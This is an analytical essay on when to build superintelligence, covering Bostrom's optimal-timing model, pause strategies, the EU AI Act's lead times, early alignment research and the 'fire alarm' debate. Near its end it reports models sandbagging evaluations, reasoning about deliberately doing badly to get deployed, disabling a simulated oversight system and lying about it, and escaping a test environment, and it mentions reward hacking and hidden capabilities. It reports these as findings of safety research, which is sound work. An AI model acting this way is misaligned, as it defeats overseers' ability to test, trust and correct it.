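In the example, the loss from delay is a tenth of the benefit. The loss could be much larger if people die in the meantime whom superintelligence would have saved. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) builds a model around those deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette,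 which people who want to stop AI often use. He also says that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is as true as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The model takes a person-affecting stance, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

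That calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets people choose a launch date. He assumes that before the launch everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life, and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research raises people's chances of survival by more than the year's deaths lower them.

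Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Another year removes 5 percentage points. A person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but an immediate launch would have killed them half the time anyway, so the delay costs them only about 1.25 points of their chance of a long life. They should wait. As the risk falls, another year of research removes less of it, and the best moment to launch comes when

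risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and s is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the risk a year). The formula gives a risk of 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, and one that starts at 20% takes eight months.

Slower progress in safety research can make it better to launch earlier. If research removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, a year's wait gains half a percentage point and loses 1.25, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once and accept an even chance of killing everyone. The same reasoning applies in the worked example when nothing is learned by waiting, except that Bostrom's assumptions make building now better than never building.

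He also tried other ways of valuing a long life. He first discounted at 3%, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. He then also assumed that life after the launch would be twice as good, and finally that each extra year matters less to a person than the one before. The table gives the best delay for some of his cases.

| Starting risk | Risk removed per year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
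|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes don't alter the basic result, and that long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and progress is neither fast nor negligible. That fits most of the table. But with a 50% risk and slow progress, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how people today value years of life they might live centuries from now. Nobody knows the starting risk or the rate of progress either, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

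### How many people would die during the wait

The model's 2.5% yearly death rate makes short waits look much worse than they are. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The higher rate gives the right average for the years people have left, but the model applies it every year. In reality most people die old, so relatively few of those alive today will die in the next few years. Superintelligence in the model rejuvenates everyone still alive at the launch, whatever their age, so the harm from waiting depends on how many people die before then.

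With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would be slightly shorter if the formula accounted for people ageing during the wait, which would raise their death rate. Even so, on Bostrom's own assumptions about what superintelligence could do, the case for hurrying is much weaker than his tables suggest.

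Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that could have been avoided. For people now alive, a year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. It might do that if the year were spent on serious safety research, but not if nobody did any. The earlier table assumed that the long halt would lead to 10 million deaths. If superintelligence would end most deaths, a ten-year halt would instead lead to about 620 million. A halt that removed a tenth of the risk would then save more lives than it lost, in expectation, only if the risk were above 78%, and one that removed half of the risk would do so only if the risk were above about 16%.

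How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on whether superintelligence is the only way to get the cures. Several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought better medicine or narrower AI systems could provide much of the benefit with less danger. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter considered a serious gap in a paper with so many calculations about safety research.

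Other commenters doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only the rich got it, delay would cause far fewer deaths than the model implies. They also pointed out that a small group might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, which would be worse than extinction.

Delay harms some people more than others. Old and sick people may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom infers that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner. He rejects the idea that people over seventy have had a full life and would gain little from more years. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

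### Whose wishes count

The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures how long and how well people live. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments on the paper that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider concern for children, and that concern for elderly parents roughly cancels it out. He acknowledged that wanting the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

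This gap is bigger than it may seem, because someone can care only about existing people and still find that nearly all of them would hate the idea of humanity ending with them. Another commenter made this point by imagining that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. On a purely person-affecting view of welfare, nothing would have gone wrong, yet almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care less about the future than about themselves and still care whether humanity has one.

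Even modest concern for later generations changes the model's results. One commenter rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Near the best date, then, waiting longer reduces the life expectancy of the living only a little and makes humanity much safer. But that average understates the sacrifice for some people, who would die before the launch and miss all the extra years.

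In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it abhorrent to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances. He notes that some of Bostrom's assumptions imply that superintelligence should be launched immediately, even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of a thousand years. His main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds a bit excessive. But he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

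The comparison with surgery works least well on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but people who refuse superintelligence are exposed to the risk anyway. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the odds. That justifies writing the paper but leaves open who should decide for 8 billion people who disagree. Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those with fatal diseases who might gladly take the gamble. Häggström asks for majority consent as a minimum, but even that would leave a minority facing a risk it had rejected.

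### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself became known for the opposite emphasis. He argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made humanity's survival more likely. On this view, individual deaths during the wait are bad, but they don't threaten humanity's future, because other people are born. The danger of delay is instead that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it.

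The formula for the best launch date also applies to this view if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate. The table assumes that this chance is 0.1% a year and that a successful superintelligence would remove it. In every row, the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What can go wrong during the wait | Yearly rate | Launch when the AI risk is | Best delay |
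|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death, at the model's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Individual death, at the world's current rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

Someone who counts future generations should therefore be far more patient, but a long wait could still be a mistake if the other dangers were growing quickly. The result also depends on the hope, which Thorstad questioned, that the present danger is temporary and that a long future lies beyond it.

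In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complicated ethics and wanted to find out what it implies by itself, as philosophers often do. Häggström nevertheless thinks this approach lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will act on, and that Bostrom is responsible for studying this question first and leaving future generations for later. The abstract gives the critics some support, because it opens by stating flatly that superintelligence is like risky surgery and unlike Russian roulette, and only then mentions the stance on which the claim depends.

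### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable enough to be dangerous, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that researchers learn most when they have the real system. Until then, they have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress slows again after they have made the easy discoveries.

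In most of his scenarios, research on the finished system reduces risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. In one such scenario, the system is available today with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%. In another, the system would normally take five years to build and the starting risk is 20%. If developers could hurry, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

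The advice depends on these rates, which are assumptions. If researchers learned little from having the finished system, or if it were too dangerous to study, there would be no reason to rush towards it, and they might learn more by approaching it slowly through weaker systems.

Bostrom also modelled safety tests, which is the part of his work closest to the idea of option value. In this version, researchers don't know whether the risk starts at 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The test is weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass it four times out of five. Testing still improved the average result in every scenario, because developers could launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures, which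 they couldn't do with a date fixed in advance. But Bostrom points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge would hold back after a bad result.

Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare timing a pause to catching a falling knife, since grabbing it too early hurts and grabbing it too late doesn't prevent the damage. People who pause too early may learn little and be unwilling to pause again, while people who pause too late may no longer be in control. They would also have to recognize the right moment. Amodei has said that everyone in Washington would know if such a system existed, but Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its capabilities.

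Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Development might shift to the military under a national security exemption, with less public oversight. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly afterward. A temporary pause might also become permanent, for example if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Waiting can therefore be irreversible too, since the option to build later has no value if nobody ever uses it.

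Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that lead at only a few months, and many of the pauses in his scenarios last more than a year. A pause that long would require rival companies, and probably rival governments, to agree to stop together, with inspectors checking that their largest computing centres were idle. Most of those arrangements would need to be in place before the dangerous system existed.

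## How long preparation takes and which work must start early

The agreements and inspections needed for a long pause would take time to set up, as would most other responses. A response's lead time is the time between starting to prepare it and having it work. People can safely wait for clear evidence only if the warning they get will be longer than the lead time.

If preparing for a danger takes longer than the time between clear evidence of it and the harm itself, anyone who waits for clear evidence will finish too late. Preparation has to start before the evidence is clear, by at least the difference between those two periods. For example, if a treaty takes six years and clear evidence comes two years before a catastrophe, negotiators have to start at least four years before the evidence is clear.

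This condition applies to preparing a response, which is often much cheaper than using it. A government can train inspectors and draft a law without closing any laboratories. The condition doesn't show whether a response is worth preparing, which still depends on p × r × L. Someone who expects clear evidence decades before any danger can accept the condition and still wait. Nobody knows G for AI, and it could be negative if the harm came before the clear evidence. T is easier to estimate, because governments have already tried to regulate AI.

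### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is a useful case because its dates are well documented. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The table also includes the release of ChatGPT for comparison.

| Date | Event | Time since the proposal |
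|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | 2 years 7 months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
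| December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

The European Commission can now demand access to an AI model for testing, require its developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover and have the model withdrawn. It took more than five years to get these powers. The rules for high-risk AI systems will take even longer, because the EU postponed them in 2026, weeks before most of them were due to apply.

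Much of this time went into building an institution. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models, and that the EU's new AI Office employs more than 125 people. Frightened legislators can pass a law much faster than this, but building up an experienced staff would still take time.

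Changing an existing law is quicker than passing a new one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment to postpone the high-risk rules. It took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act took more than three years. This is only one example, and companies are less likely to resist a delay than a new duty, but it suggests that having even an imperfect law in place can make the next response faster.

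### Collingridge's dilemma

People who start early may prepare for the wrong thing. David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they find out, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes proved worse, people had built towns around the car.

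The first draft of the AI Act had a similar gap. It regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models that could do thousands of things. Coulter and Mukherjee (2023), in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, found the word "chatbot" only once in the draft's 108 pages. Critics took this as proof that regulators can't keep up.

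Uuk disagrees, pointing out that the Future of Life Institute (his employer) and others warned about the gap in August 2021, and that EU governments began discussing it that November, a year before ChatGPT. Uuk helped shape the final Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, so he is defending his own work, but the dates support him. The EU was also lucky. As the Berkman Klein Center (2023) noted, ChatGPT appeared while the European Parliament was still considering the Act and could easily add to it.

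In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma when explaining why Anthropic didn't ask for stricter rules in 2023 and 2024. He thought laws written then would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write better rules. In 2026 he wants outsiders to test models, by law, and governments to be able to block dangerous ones. He worries that even the early steps governments are taking are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting may have improved his proposals, but it also left less time to put them in place.

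Amodei adds that AI may "perhaps relatively soon" need controls closer to those on nuclear materials, but he doesn't want to get ahead of events. His caution is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Congress can take several years to act, unless work on the stricter controls starts well before anyone needs them. He does want to lay the foundations for a faster response, which would reduce T.

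### Early and late work

Some kinds of preparation are better done late. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short July 2014 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learns that another risk was more serious, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

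Course setting, which means working out what to aim for, should come early. A movement that is training specialists in the wrong risk wastes less effort if it finds out in its second year than in its twentieth. Discussing whether AI could cause extinction is largely course setting, so by Ord's analysis it should happen near the beginning.

Self-improvement should also come early. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. The earlier a regulator hires people who understand AI, the longer it can use their expertise.

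Growth means using work now to get more work done later. Money invested at a few per cent a year might pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

The last effect, serial depth, applies to work that people have to do in order. If a safety problem requires five discoveries that each take two years and build on the one before, solving it takes ten years however many researchers work on it. This favours starting early, but Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved only a couple of years. The AI Act suggests that the delay can be longer in government, since the EU had to agree on an AI Office before it could staff one,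 and staff it before it could enforce anything.

Ord concluded in 2014 that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leave more research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Both figures were guesses. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other scientists. When the Global Priorities Project cross-posted the paper to the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader went further, arguing that it takes interesting research to attract researchers, because talking about research attracts people who like to talk.

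The advice assumed there was plenty of time. In the survey Ord used, the typical expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and leading researchers put that date at 2050. The decade he allotted to groundwork ended in 2024, so the same reasoning now favours much more direct research on AI safety.

### Whether early safety research was well aimed

In 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that direct research should start immediately. His argument had five steps:

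1. People will eventually build human-level AI, unless they destroy themselves first.
2. AI will go on improving until it is far above human level.
3. Human survival will then depend on whether its goals match ours.
4. Research now can improve the chances that they do.
5. Since it can, people should probably start now.

He was more than 95% sure of each of the first three steps and about 50% sure of each of the last two. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are true, the whole argument has a 21% to 25% chance of being right. That was easily enough to justify AI safety research, which cost little then. According to Alexander, the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had ever spent on AI risk.

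Most of his commenters accepted the first three steps but saw no point in working on the problem yet. They compared it to asking Alan Turing in 1945 to prevent computer hacking. Turing might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so German spies couldn't read them.

Alexander replied that researchers in 2015 were looking for problems that would affect many kinds of AI, not trying to write a conscience for a machine built in 2075. One such problem was wireheading, in which an AI trained to seek reward might tamper with the reward instead of doing its task. The name comes from people with electrodes in their brains who press a button to stimulate themselves and neglect everything else. Alexander also gave reasons not to leave the work to later researchers who would know more about AI. A system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, and AI might go from human level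 to far beyond it within months or days. Both would make G smaller, the first by delaying clear evidence and the second by bringing the harm closer.

Some of the early work proved relevant. Alexander expected future AI to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and companies now rely heavily on this method. The racing program that went in circles to collect points was an early case of a system earning its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Alexander also worried that someone could control an AI by threatening it with an absurdly large punishment, as in Pascal's wager, but this has mattered little so far because language models don't usually make decisions by multiplying probabilities and payoffs.

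The research plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had similarly uneven results. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote at length about idealised reasoners. For example, they asked how an AI that relies on formal proof could trust a more intelligent successor, which Gödel's theorems on the limits of proof make difficult. Companies have instead built AI by training neural networks, with little visible influence from this theory.

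Other parts of the plan have held up better. It described the shutdown problem: how to design an AI that switches off when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. MIRI had only partial solutions, but the theorists identified the problem years before there were systems to test it on. Researchers now run experiments on whether AI models try to preserve themselves.

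Soares and Fallenstein also argued that nobody could write down everything people want, so AI would have to learn it from data. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies later used this method to turn language models into helpful chatbots, and it is probably the most widely used result of alignment research from before 2020. It hasn't solved alignment, since a system can learn to please the people rating it without sharing their aims. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which probably intensified the competition to build better ones.

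The commenters were therefore mostly right that researchers in 2015 couldn't work out solutions for systems nobody had seen. But the researchers found problems that later appeared in real systems, and at least one line of work produced a method the whole industry uses. Nobody could have predicted which line would do so, which is a reason to fund several small programmes early instead of one large one. Starting early also didn't guarantee finishing in time. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research was going too slowly, and it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

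### Planning without an arrival date

How much preparation people can still finish depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 that nobody knows when that will be and that people should plan accordingly. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, but his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrower range.

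Ord warns politicians against choosing whichever plausible date for AI's arrival suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. People also can't wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it will probably last until the events are upon them, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, while some people work on projects that would help only if AI arrives late.

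A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it might be too late to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but he now meets many people who work on these risks because they read it.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, expects much less time. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. By spring its dates were getting earlier again, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them only slightly earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast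 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%. The surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but also to treat the new dates as imprecise.

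Others who follow the field disagree about how much to trust forecasts of fast AI progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. However, he used little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

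If a slow project has a probability s of finishing before transformative AI arrives, it is a better choice than a quick one only if it is worth more than 1/s times as much. Ord's forecast gives a five-year project an 80% chance of finishing in time, so it would have to be worth more than 1.25 times as much. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts put that chance at 35% to 65% at most, so the project would have to be worth at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as much. That rules out many slow projects but not the best ones, since Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

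The AI Act shows how much an early start can matter. Because the EU began in 2021, the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2026, even though the Act's first draft had no rules for the models that now worry people most. If the EU had begun only when ChatGPT appeared and had taken just as long, the Commission would have gained those powers in about February 2028. On the November forecast, AI that could replace the best human researchers would probably have arrived by then.

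## Whether decisive evidence would come in time

The amount of warning people would get before an AI catastrophe is harder to judge than the time they need to prepare. With most dangers, earlier cases show how much warning to expect, but people cannot learn from an earlier human extinction. Any evidence that comes in time has to be indirect, from experiments on weaker AI systems, accidents that people survive, or theory. Much of the dispute is about whether such evidence could persuade anyone who doubts the danger now.

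### What someone would have to show

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of AI. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use their abilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. Evidence for one condition is only weak evidence for the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways control could fail, makes the similar point that tests showing a system can do something harmful don't show when it would try, or whether its deployment would let the harm happen.

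A sceptic can therefore accept almost any single finding and still doubt the risk. A model that deceives its testers may be too weak to do damage, and a very capable model may never try to. Only an AI system actually getting out of control would be evidence for all three conditions at once. That evidence would come too late if the system were powerful, but a weak system would give people a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger is real.

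Proving that there is no danger would be even harder, because someone would have to show that no future system will ever meet all three conditions. Testing models can't show this even in principle, because no test can predict what a model's owners will decide to do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

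### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The best-known argument that decisive evidence won't come in time is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was writing about AGI, or AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. The essay starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

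Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by removing that fear. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms go off when nothing is burning. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm. People would be able to argue about the signs until AGI arrived, and there would never be a moment when everyone agreed that it was time to act.

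Yudkowsky's evidence was partly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that everyone outside the leading project knows even less than Wright and Fermi did, so they will be more surprised. He also thought AI researchers were judging the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies hire experts for problems that a student couldn't solve in a week.

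At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. The best systems at the time got 50% to 60% of these right. A few months later a new method reached about 70%, and by 2019 systems had passed 90%.

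A reader commenting on the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on insights that arrive this unpredictably, forecasts of the time remaining won't get shorter as it approaches.

Not every technology takes experts by surprise. People saw the Moon landing coming for most of a decade, and Yudkowsky didn't count how many inventions arrived roughly when experts expected them. AI forecasts have also changed considerably in response to evidence, as the AI Futures Project's did in November 2026.

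In his stronger argument, Yudkowsky asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, they aren't waiting for more evidence about the date.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of this but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thought alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways, by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or letting someone in authority order everybody out.

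If even fires have no alarm of the kind Yudkowsky describes, the lack of one for AI is less worrying. Grace describes how people usually respond to a possible fire. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern builds as evidence and discussion accumulate, and a few people who risk embarrassment early make it easier for the rest to respond. The wish to look calm slows this process but doesn't stop it. She concludes that people should keep assessing the evidence as it comes and correct for their bias towards nonchalance, rather than leap into action merely because no alarm will ever sound.

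She also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. A person who writes such a rule long before an emergency, for other people to follow, doesn't look frightened.

Events since then have supported Grace's view that concern would become respectable. In 2017 few prominent people talked about extinction by AI. By September 2026 company heads, Nobel laureates and senators of both American parties had done so, though no single event had made the subject acceptable. But Yudkowsky was right that people wouldn't agree on a threshold. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it meant. Its example of a warning shot is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory.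 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 and broke out of a test environment in 2026, but people still disagree about how close the danger is.

### What tests had found by late 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. They were less sure that tests would reveal when systems became capable enough. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in use. In one of their examples, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

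The gap matters more if a model can detect that it is being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote reasoning about whether the task was a test of its alignment, and whether it should do badly on purpose so that OpenAI would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. When told to achieve a goal at all costs, some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Penalising such behaviour in training reduces it, but can teach a model to hide it from monitors.

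Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in contrived experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. But some of their reassuring findings soon became outdated. They wrote that agents could not yet work autonomously for long periods because they lost track of long tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend without human direction.

Even so, the overall assessment changed little. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found growing evidence of the separate abilities that an escape would need, but no evidence that existing systems could combine them to cause a full loss of control. In October, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence as weak, but they attributed this to immature tests and warned against concluding that the risk was low.

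### Why passing a test proves less than failing one

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and that a test flags half of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. It then flags 59 models, 50 of which are dangerous, so a flagged model has about an 85% chance of being dangerous. Of the 941 models that pass, 50 are also dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 5%. The table compares this test with two worse ones, also using invented figures.

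| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Safe models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good test | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5% |
| Test that dangerous models usually recognise | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |
| Contrived test that trips up safe models | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

When dangerous models can recognise a test, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is safe, though a fail is still alarming. More tests may not help. If a model passed ten tests like the one in the first row, and each had an independent chance of catching it, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to about 1 in 8,000. But if it recognised all ten for the same reason, ten passes would be little more evidence of safety than one.

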